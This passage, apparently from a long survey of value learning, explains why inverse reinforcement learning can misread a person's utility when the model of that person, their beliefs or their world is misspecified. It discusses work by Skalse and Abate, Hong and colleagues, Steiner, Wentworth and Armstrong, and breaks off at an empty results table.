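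In the main example, the system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants patients to recover. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover under A, and half recover under B. The system then has to treat people who are also taking a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

The training data contain no information about how the other 60% would respond to treatment if their blood pressure were good, so the system could believe anything about them. Its expected recovery rate for A could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and for B anywhere from 20% to 80%. A's advantage over B therefore lies between −40 and 80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the training data perfectly. In one, A cures 80% of patients and B cures 20%.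 In the other, A cures 40% and B cures 80%.

With different data, the observer could rule out a treatment. If 80% of the patients in training had had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, A would cure at least 80% and B at most 60%, so the system would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for interventions like this drug, the observer can exclude a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, they can't exclude any decision.

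Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in familiar conditions. One example is a system's belief that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with this belief, because nobody observes the same patient as a member of both groups.

All these bounds assume that the observer can see the utility the system is maximising. The system may instead have learned a different measure, such as one with a slightly different definition of recovery. If its measure agrees with the observed one in at least 90% of the cases where a patient appears to have recovered, the range for A's advantage widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range runs from −1 to 1, and the system's past behaviour doesn't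 help predict its choice.

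## What happens when the model of the person is slightly wrong

Observers usually know more about how a person plans than Armstrong and Mindermann assumed, and have a roughly correct model, such as Boltzmann-rationality with a plausible discount factor. The model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the person's real decision process. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function.

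### Predicting the choice, missing the utility

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2017), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a reason to doubt that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's utility function when the model of the person is slightly wrong. Training adjusts the model to predict the person's choices as well as possible. The utility function is a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses to make predictions but that nobody observes. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the choices, training on enough data will find it, apart from the ambiguities already described. Otherwise, training finds the setting that predicts the choices best, and the latent variable takes whatever values improve those predictions, even if they don't match the person's utility.

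Steinhardt compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 for data between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 5 for data between x = 2 and x = 3. More data from the same range won't fix this error, whereas it would reduce overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits the noise.

His main example is a model of which drinks people buy. People want cold drinks on hot days, but the model doesn't include temperature. It may attribute the change in purchases to something that happened to vary with temperature, such as a discount the shop ran in July. Its estimates of what each customer likes may become less certain. Or it may move the utilities of the drinks closer together, so that random noise can account for customers switching between them.

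The last effect can be large. Suppose a customer chooses a cold drink over a hot one 95% of the time on hot days and 5% of the time on cold days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A Boltzmann-rational model that omits temperature fits the overall even split by assigning the drinks the same utility. The true utilities differ by 2.9 every day, in favour of the cold drink on hot days and the hot drink on cold days. The model correctly predicts each drink's share of the year's sales, but if the customer moves somewhere that is always hot, it will still predict that they choose the cold drink 50% of the time, when the correct figure is 95%.

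Timber auctions are a more important case, because economists use bidders' inferred utilities to predict behaviour under new auction designs.

Steinhardt proposes that an inferred utility should give good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. To meet this standard, it would have to be right about every feature that would affect an action in one of those situations. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes the hypothetical situations.

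A commenter on the essay objected that a capable learner would notice the curve and stop fitting a line. The objection holds for errors that show up in the data. For example, a learner with dated receipts could discover the seasons. But some wrong models of a person fit the data perfectly, as the indifferent planner does, and others fit almost perfectly.

### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt applied the argument to inverse reinforcement learning in a follow-up essay with Owain Evans, another AI researcher. They describe three parts of the model that an observer can easily get wrong.

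An observer may misjudge which actions were available. If the observer thinks someone could have taken a bus that doesn't run, they may infer that the person strongly dislikes buses. The observer may also misjudge what the person knew, and conclude that someone who walks to a closed café wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the observer may conclude that the person wants to reset it.

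Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but small mistakes about how the person pursues that goal could bring its accuracy below 99%, and training would then favour the first model.

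Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the correct model to also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the task, but they don't find this reassuring. They point out that researchers had expected language models built on tree-structured grammar to predict the next word better than models that treated language as a simple sequence, but the simpler models did better.

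They also ran a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The work has a reward of −1, and completing the task has a larger positive reward. One learner assumed that she planned optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. It predicted her delays correctly, but after six days of them it was very confident, wrongly, that she valued completion too little to justify the work. When she finally did the task, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she valued completion so little.

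### Which errors a model tolerates

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead, but not which errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies these errors for the three most common behavioural models. All three are misspecified for people, since researchers can detect differences between human data and data generated by the models.

Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and g the process that really produces the person's policy. If the true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function R′ for which

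f(R′) = g(R*)

Suppose a person with reward function R* behaves according to g, but we infer their reward function using the model f. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if every reward function R′ that fits the behaviour under f is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f would lead to a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

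Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
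| Entropy-maximising | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The optimal model is so fragile because it treats every action the person ever takes as one of the best. If the person in the gym example rests one evening in four, an observer using this model has to conclude that resting is just as good as walking.

The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust to such errors. Suppose the person picks the better option 90% of the time, however large or small its advantage. The log-odds of walking are then log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so the observer infers that walking is worth 2.2 more than resting, when the true difference is 1. The inferred reward still ranks walking higher, so a machine that acts on it will choose correctly, but it may choose wrongly once the size of the difference matters. If a new charge lowers the value of walking by 1.5, walking is worth 0.5 less than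 resting, but the machine will calculate that it is worth 0.7 more.

Errors about the temperature are safer, because they only change the scale of the inferred rewards.

Skalse and Abate place the entropy-maximising model between the other two. An entropy-maximising agent values randomness in its future choices, so its most frequent action isn't always the best. Suppose one restaurant serves a single dish worth 2 and another serves ten dishes worth 1 each. Ignoring discounting, the agent values the second restaurant at 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.3 and goes there more often, although the first has the best dish.

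### Small errors about patience and the environment

By either standard, none of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. This matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But under these standards, a tiny error in the reward function is as much a failure as a huge one, and Skalse and Abate initially assumed that nearly correct parameters would give similar optimal policies.

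Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tested the effect of a slightly wrong model using a graded measure of the difference between two reward functions, called a STARC distance. To compute it, they remove the parts of each function that never affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, such as potential shaping, then rescale both functions to the same size and measure how far apart they are. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees low regret from optimising one function in place of the other, relative to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies.

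They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of the transition probabilities. Both results require only that actions sometimes affect what happens next, and that the behavioural model ignores the usual ambiguities, as almost any sensible model does.

In the gym example, the person's discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. Resting and the sofa have rewards of zero. Each row of the table gives a reward function that, at the assumed discount factor, exactly accounts for the person walking 73% of the time.

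| Reward per period at the gym | Reward for walking | Total value of walking, assumed factor (0.51) | Total value of walking, true factor (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.08 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −9.41 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 50 | −51.04 | 1 | −1.04 |

The first row is almost correct. But if the observer picks the last row and a machine then plans with the true discount factor, the machine will keep the person at home. The small error has a large effect because it multiplies a very large reward. If the machine kept the wrong discount factor when planning, the two errors would cancel and it would choose walking.

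Skalse and Abate illustrate a mistake about transition probabilities with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right or along either of the two rightward diagonals, with equal probability. If the person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, the average is 1, so they often try to move right. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery will conclude that they like moving straight right, although it is the only one of the three outcomes they dislike.

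A further theorem concerns any small difference between the real policy and the policy the model predicts. Suppose one person values walking 0.01 more than resting, and another values it 0.01 less. The first walks 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their preferences are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1, but a tiny error in the model could make an observer mistake one for the other.

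Skalse and Abate accept that people are unlikely to be so nearly indifferent. But requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave the person almost indifferent between the options. The observer would have to assume that the choice makes a real difference to the person.

### A bound on the error

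*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it starts by proving a pessimistic theorem. The reward function has parameters θ, and the observer estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters. The error in the model of the person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's action and the probability the model gives it. It is zero when the two probabilities always match.

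The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the setting of a dial. For any model and any finite record of actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error.

Hong and colleagues give the example of a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. The person generally prefers low settings but greatly overvalues an interval at the top. The interval is so narrow that the model's overall error is tiny. If the only recorded action falls inside it, the observer infers a preference for high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to match the recorded actions exactly.

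Their main result rules out such cases with two assumptions. The first is that only one value of θ fits the data best when the model is correct. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. This must hold for both the person and the model. Then

E‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D]

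where θ′ is the estimate, θ* is the truth, and D is the divergence at the true parameters. The average on the left is over possible records of behaviour, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. If the divergence halves, so does the upper limit on the squared error.

In the gym example, suppose the observer knows everything except the gym's reward per period, which lies between 0 and 4 and is actually 2. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts a 73% chance of walking, but the person also has a slight habit of walking, which raises the actual rate to 78%. The divergence is 0.0064 and c is about 0.035, so the squared error is at most about 0.36 and the estimate must be within about 0.6 of the true reward. The observer infers a reward of 2.27.

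Log-concavity means roughly that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues show that this fails in a simple navigation problem, where moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition seems natural for simple tastes, since making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't turn a chocolate lover towards vanilla.

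They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. If the person uses a discount factor of γ* and the model assumes γ′, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ*))

The limit is proportional to the error, but it can be very loose. One of the paper's experiments has five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's own discount factor were 0.97, the formula would guarantee only that the divergence is at most 500. The squared error in the reward can't exceed 9 in that experiment, so the limit would be informative only if c were above 100.

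### The experiments

Because the formulas can be so loose, experiments are a better guide to the size of errors in practice. Hong and colleagues first used three small grids of 8 by 4 squares. An agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer point with a reward of 1, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's reward, knowing only that it was between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were too short-sighted. In both cases, small divergences between the learner's model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward, and these errors grew less than proportionally.

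The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. The results were similar for demonstrators who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play.

Finally, ten people played a simplified version, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then built models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of the human policy grew.

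This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Each experiment had a single unknown number, and the learner knew the form of the reward function. Each model in the series was also a direct step towards the correct one. Researchers who improve a model of people don't have the true policy to mix in, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had offset it.

### Why the conclusions differ

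Both sets of theorems can be true because they apply to different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that one set of parameters fits best, which excludes potential shaping. In the gym example with the wrong discount factor, an observer who already knew that walking has a reward of −1 would infer a reward of 1.92 for the gym instead of 2. That knowledge would rule out the reward function with 50 for the gym and −51.04 for walking. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and their worst cases depend on this.

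The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can mislead in both directions. Doubling every reward produces a large distance but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while two tiny reward functions are close together even if they are opposites. Skalse and Abate also find the log-concavity condition opaque, and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish when it should hold.

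Hong and colleagues chose their measure because some new environment can always magnify a small disagreement between two reward functions, so they saw no way to bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment in advance. The reason is fair, but it means their bound doesn't limit the harm a machine could do by acting on the reward.

Hong and colleagues limit the average error over possible datasets, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every reward function, so a single contrived counterexample is enough to defeat it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that some guarantees might hold if unlikely reward functions were excluded. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, an error in the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward function hasn't been excluded.

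### Improving the model gradually

Hong and colleagues prove that a better model of human behaviour lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred rewards. The error itself could still rise for a while beneath that limit, so the theorem is slightly weaker than their conclusion that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred rewards.

Skalse and Abate's results suggest which parts of the model of the person are most worth improving. A better estimate of how noisy a person's choices are does little to improve the ranking of policies. Errors about the person's patience or how the environment works are more dangerous, but reducing them provides no guarantee unless the observer also narrows the range of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

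Researchers can check whether a change to the model has helped by testing the model's predictions in a second environment. For example, if the gym closes, the first reward function in the discount-factor table predicts that the person will walk 25% of the time, close to the true 27%. The other two predict almost no walking.

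## Whether values can be separated from a model of the world

In the examples so far, the observer and the person share a list of states, such as "gym" and "sofa", and the reward function assigns a number to each. A capable machine that learns about the world from raw data will build its own model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to "gym". Before it can learn how much the person wants to go to the gym, it has to work out what the person means by a gym. Some researchers have concluded that such a machine could not represent human utility separately from its model of the world.

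### Steiner's argument

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, makes this case in *The AI is the model* (2019). He had hoped to find something like a utility function, concerned only with preferences, that a designer could plug into a separate planner. His argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. People want things under their own concepts. Steiner's example is wanting to go to the gym, which is not a wish for a particular arrangement of atoms.
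2. Those concepts exist only inside a model of the person's world. To see that "Charlie wants to go to the gym", a machine needs a model of Charlie as someone with desires, and also needs his notions of "go" and "gym".
3. A utility function that did without this model would have to score complete histories of the world, because people care about duration and change. It would be too large to build or use.
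4. The planner must therefore keep consulting the model to find out how good its options are.
5. If designers train the whole system together, each part adapts to the others, "like two trees growing intertwined".

Steiner concludes that, except in special cases, the whole machine will play the role of "human values", rather than any one part of it.

He also points out that people have views about how others should interpret their wishes. For example, Charlie might want a machine to ignore whatever he asks for after midnight. If the machine respected such views, they would change how it infers his values, and perhaps how it makes decisions. A full statement of his preferences would then include instructions for building much of the machine.

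### Is the utility function too large?

Someone who chooses once a day between walking and resting has 2³⁶⁵ possible histories in a year, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a table with a score for each, but a rule such as "2 for each visit to the gym, minus 1 for each walk" scores them all in one line. Steiner accepts that we want a compressed version. He objects that the rule can't count visits without some way to recognise a gym, and that once we include everything of this kind, we have more or less the entire AI.

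In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, notes that a planner doesn't need to know total utility either, only how utility changes with the things its actions affect. Someone deciding whether to go to the gym tonight may care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, but they can leave it out of the decision because going to the gym won't affect it.

Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) goes further and drops the utility function over complete histories. In one example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads an endless history day by day can't score the history in which nobody presses the button, because it never finishes reading. An agent can still make decisions. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it will press the button at some point, it values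 its prospects at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and it can revise this figure as the days pass.

Demski draws on the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an alternative to Savage's theory. It assigns values directly to any event the agent can think about, and requires only that these values be consistent with each other. If an evening at the gym is worth 4 when the gym is open and 0 when it is closed, and the agent thinks it is open with probability 0.75, then "going to the gym" must be worth 3. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) adds that this framework works better for agents that think about themselves, and doesn't require them to consider events they believe impossible.

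A reviewer of Demski's essay doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and objected that the framework doesn't explain what language the agent uses to describe events. But even if Demski is right that nobody has to build an enormous utility function, his alternative doesn't separate values from beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to going to the gym. That number depends on both how much the agent likes the gym and how likely it thinks the gym is to be open. If the agent learns that the gym is open only half the time, the value falls to 2, although the agent likes the gym as much as before.

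### A short program that calls a large library

Suppose a programmer writes the gym rewards as two lines of code, one giving 2 for each period at the gym and the other giving −1 for each walk. The code calls a library a million times longer that recognises gyms and walks. The two lines are still a distinct program, because anyone can read them, change the 2 to a 3, or use them with a different planner.

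An agent's values don't become inseparable from its model of the world just because it consults them often. A chess program's search may call its evaluation function millions of times before choosing a move, but programmers can still replace either one and keep the other.

A utility function that needs a model of the world therefore can't be self-contained, but it can still be separate from the model. The difference matters when someone moves the utility function to a new machine. If the new machine's model counts a garage with an exercise bike as a gym, the same utility function will send the person to the garage. To preserve the function's meaning, someone has to move the original model with it or give the new machine an equivalent one.

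It can also be hard to separate the library from the values. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner discusses someone who wants to stay healthy. With present technology, "stay healthy" and "keep these organs in good condition" lead to much the same choices. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve their body would refuse. A library function called "healthy" has to use one of these two meanings, so it contains part of what the person values even though it looks like a factual description.

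In the extreme case, the program is a single line that calls the library to compute how good an outcome is. It is separate only in the same trivial sense as the stored log-frequencies in the film example, because all the content is elsewhere.

### Does joint training entangle the parts?

Suppose a system calculates the future benefit of walking by multiplying a stored value for the gym by the weight its planner gives to the next period. The correct numbers are 4 and 0.5, which give 2. If designers train both numbers together to predict the person's walks, 8 and 0.25 will fit equally well, because the predictions depend only on the product. If an engineer later installs a planner with the correct weight, the system will calculate 8 × 0.5 = 4, twice the right answer.

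But if designers fix the planner's weight at 0.5, or require the same stored value to work with several planners whose weights they know, only a stored value of 4 will fit. Both options require designers to know in advance how the person weighs the future. Steiner's image of intertwined trees therefore applies to one way of training a system rather than to learning in general.

Parts of a model can also look more separate than they are. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) examines features, the components that interpretability researchers extract from a trained model to stand for concepts. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but adjusting it often affected many, even in idealised settings. An engineer who found a component that responded only to the gym's value therefore could not assume that changing it would affect nothing else. The features stood for concepts rather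 than utilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a learned utility would be separate. Comparing learners with and without a reward component is a more direct test.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay is about the inputs to the utility function. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world. They infer these things from what they see and hear, and may infer them wrongly. Wentworth asks what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in a machine's model.

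His simplest example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If a machine adopts the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, which has no ghosts, the utility function is missing an input.

The difficulty also arises with things that do exist. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out. A machine can't treat this hope as a wish to believe that the missing person is happy, because it could then satisfy the wish with a forged letter.

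Wentworth describes a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The machine may learn that the person wants to keep mass killings out of the news.

Even a perfect planner's choices can leave some of their values unknown. If nothing a person does will ever affect a certain stranger, none of their choices can reveal how much they value that stranger's happiness. This does no harm while only the person is acting, but it becomes a problem when a machine that can affect the stranger acts on the person's behalf.

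The previous section described Steinhardt's warning about latent variables, that an observer may have the wrong model of the person. Wentworth adds that the person may have the wrong model of the world, and that designers can't choose a better one for them.

None of this implies that the utility function can't be a separate object. Wentworth himself locates the conceptual difficulty in the "pointers" and not in the "values". A reviewer of the essay sketched a formal version in which the two come apart. The person has a coarse model of the world, loose enough to fit many detailed theories, and a reward function r defined on its states. Each detailed theory comes with a translation, ι, from its own states s to states of the coarse model. The reward for a detailed state is then

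r(ι(s))

Here r is the short program and ι is the library. If physicists replace one theory of matter with another, ι changes and r stays the same. The reviewer also thought that the machine should adopt the person's prior beliefs along with the utility function, so that its actions would make sense from the person's point of view. In that case, r would be separate but would still be transferred together with the prior beliefs.

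### When a concept survives translation

A translation like ι may not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concept. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, and each agent has a latent variable that accounts for all of the connection between the observables. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when each observable alone is enough to work out hers.

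For example, suppose Alice can tell whether the gym is open from its lit windows or from its full car park. Once she knows that it is open, she learns nothing more about the car park from the windows. Bob may think in different terms, but any variable he uses to explain why lit windows and full car parks go together must contain the information that the gym is open. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either the windows or the car park as his variable, and Alice's concept would have to be recoverable from whichever he used.

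The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and nearly always gets the same majority result in both. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

Concepts that meet these conditions don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show where they are in another agent's model. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual account of his research, argues that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. If so, the theorem would help a machine with concepts like "open" and "gym" but not with some of the things people care about most.

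Wentworth nevertheless plans to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then direct the AI's search towards it. The target would be a separate goal that depends on a large model, so he evidently doesn't think the pointers problem rules out separation.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

A separate utility function is easier to inspect and could be corrected without rebuilding the planner. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour doesn't determine preferences, proposed a way to construct such a function. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) describes his programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions.

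Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations within a person's own mental model and hold everything else fixed. "I would rather be rich than poor" is one. He defines these comparisons as preferences, which is a normative assumption. His method collects them, gives each a weight, extends them to situations the person has not considered, and adds them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these change the weights. The result is a utility function over the history of the world and the person's own state.

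Armstrong therefore agrees with Steiner that preferences exist within a person's model, but disagrees about what a machine can do next. He wants a utility function because it is easier to move between agents and situations, and more likely to stay stable if an agent modifies itself. He does not claim to discover this function. He constructs it, and other reasonable choices in constructing it would give a different one.

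Steiner was sympathetic to the programme but thought it relied too heavily on hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers had spent years designing features, and then larger models with more computing power did better without them. He also suspected that most of the difficulty lay in extracting the partial preferences, since a machine would already need to understand people well to identify the mental model behind a remark. He was more worried about preferences about how to reason, because people often say things about this that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

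He doubted that prediction alone would teach a machine the right concepts. Human values appear at a level more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and he expected training for accuracy to push a machine towards finer detail. A commenter replied that human brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet travellers learn what foreigners value. The commenter suggested that a machine could find every reasonable way to extend a person's preferences, construct cases where these extensions disagree, and ask the person about them.

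Later evidence favours the commenter on whether machines learn human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that today's neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. This evidence doesn't refute Steiner's prediction, which concerned a system with almost unlimited resources. His worry about new situations also remains. Asking someone whether they would accept artificial organs can settle what they mean by "healthy", but only if they have a considered answer.

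In a later essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner urges researchers to stop looking for people's "True Values" and find a way to do without them. He asks anyone with a favourite method to explain how it models people and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Armstrong's programme could pass that test, because it doesn't depend on there being a single correct utility function.

### Values that follow from other values

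Armstrong's method has to extend a limited set of preferences to situations the person has never considered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that this is easier than it looks because people value many things as means to other things they value. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from the cousin's presumed interest in staying healthy, not from any behaviour towards scorpions.

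He expresses the idea in a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Each impact is the expected value of the other outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. If flu is worth −50 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, her expected loss from flu is 5 without the vaccine and 2 with it. Vaccination is therefore worth 3 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value.

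A utility function that records only "vaccinated: 3" for Miriam omits why she values vaccination. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, its value to her falls to 0, but the recorded figure stays at 3. De Font-Reaulx argues that such simple utility functions hide the structure of human values, and that inverse reinforcement learning fails to distinguish reward from total value.

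The second charge is too broad, because the soft Bellman equation already distinguishes an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to. But an observer who sees only that Miriam gets vaccinated can't tell whether she likes vaccinations or dislikes flu, just as the observer of the open gym couldn't tell whether the person liked the walk or the gym.

His formula also helps to show which kind of value a machine could store separately. V changes whenever Miriam's beliefs change, so it can't be independent of her model of the world. The intrinsic values, r, can stay the same while her beliefs change, and there may be far fewer of them. They still depend on her concepts, because a machine has to know what she counts as flu. De Font-Reaulx supports his claim with everyday examples and neuroscientific work on how people compute value, but doesn't test whether a machine can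 recover r.

He leaves open what a machine should do when someone's values depend on false beliefs. Suppose a smoker gets 2 units of enjoyment from smoking and believes it is harmless. In fact, smoking adds 5 percentage points to their risk of a disease worth −100 units. Smoking is worth 2 by the smoker's beliefs and 2 − (0.05 × 100) = −3 by accurate ones. A machine that stores r apart from the beliefs can calculate both figures, but it needs a further assumption to decide which to act on.

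## Simulations with biased demonstrators

An observer who infers a real person's reward function has nothing to check the result against. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because biases may distort what people report as well as what they do. In a simulation, researchers choose the reward function, write a planner with a known bias, and use the two to generate behaviour. They then show a learner only the behaviour and compare the reward it infers with the one they chose. The drawback is that simulated demonstrators have only the biases that researchers thought to include.

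### Biases written in by hand

Researchers who suspect a particular bias can build it into the observer's model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. It represents the agent as a short program with adjustable utilities, beliefs, noise and discounting, and uses Bayesian inference to find which settings could have produced a given path.

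In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop was closer to where she started, so her path is inefficient whichever kind of food she prefers. Under the model, either she acts very randomly or she is a naïve planner who gave in to temptation. If she is naïve, the café must be worth more to her than donuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts. Her mistake therefore narrows down her utilities in a way that an efficient trip would not.

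In another example, the agent chooses the donut chain twice, and the third time goes to the café by a long route that avoids the donut chain. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the third trip as noise.

The researchers compared these conclusions with people's judgements rather than with a known reward. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. Even close agreement would show only that the model's assumptions about temptation resemble the judges'. The researchers also wanted a better standard than human judgement.

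### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of specifying it. Their demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A move sometimes failed and sent the demonstrator sideways. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Of the other five, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naïve, one sophisticated), one was a short-sighted planner, and two misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed (one overconfident, one underconfident). Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made 12 in all.

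The learner's planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the repeated substitution that solves the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The researchers could calculate how small changes to the network's weights or the rewards would alter the predicted actions, so they could adjust either to fit the demonstrations.

Shah and his colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2020), Shah said he could not define this formally, because a planner that follows a different rule in each grid is still technically one planner. He relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Simplicity alone does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, so the researchers needed a further assumption and tried two.

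The first assumption was that the learner has some of the true rewards. It received 8,000 demonstrations, each a policy for one grid, along with the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids. It used these 7,000 to train the planner, then kept the planner fixed and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000 grids. The second assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Without giving the learner any true rewards for the demonstrations, the researchers trained the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the 8,000 demonstrations.

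For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adjusting the network to the real demonstrator.

They scored each inferred reward function by computing its best policy and measuring how much true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square, so a learner could score well with a rough idea of the rest. The table gives average scores.

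| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
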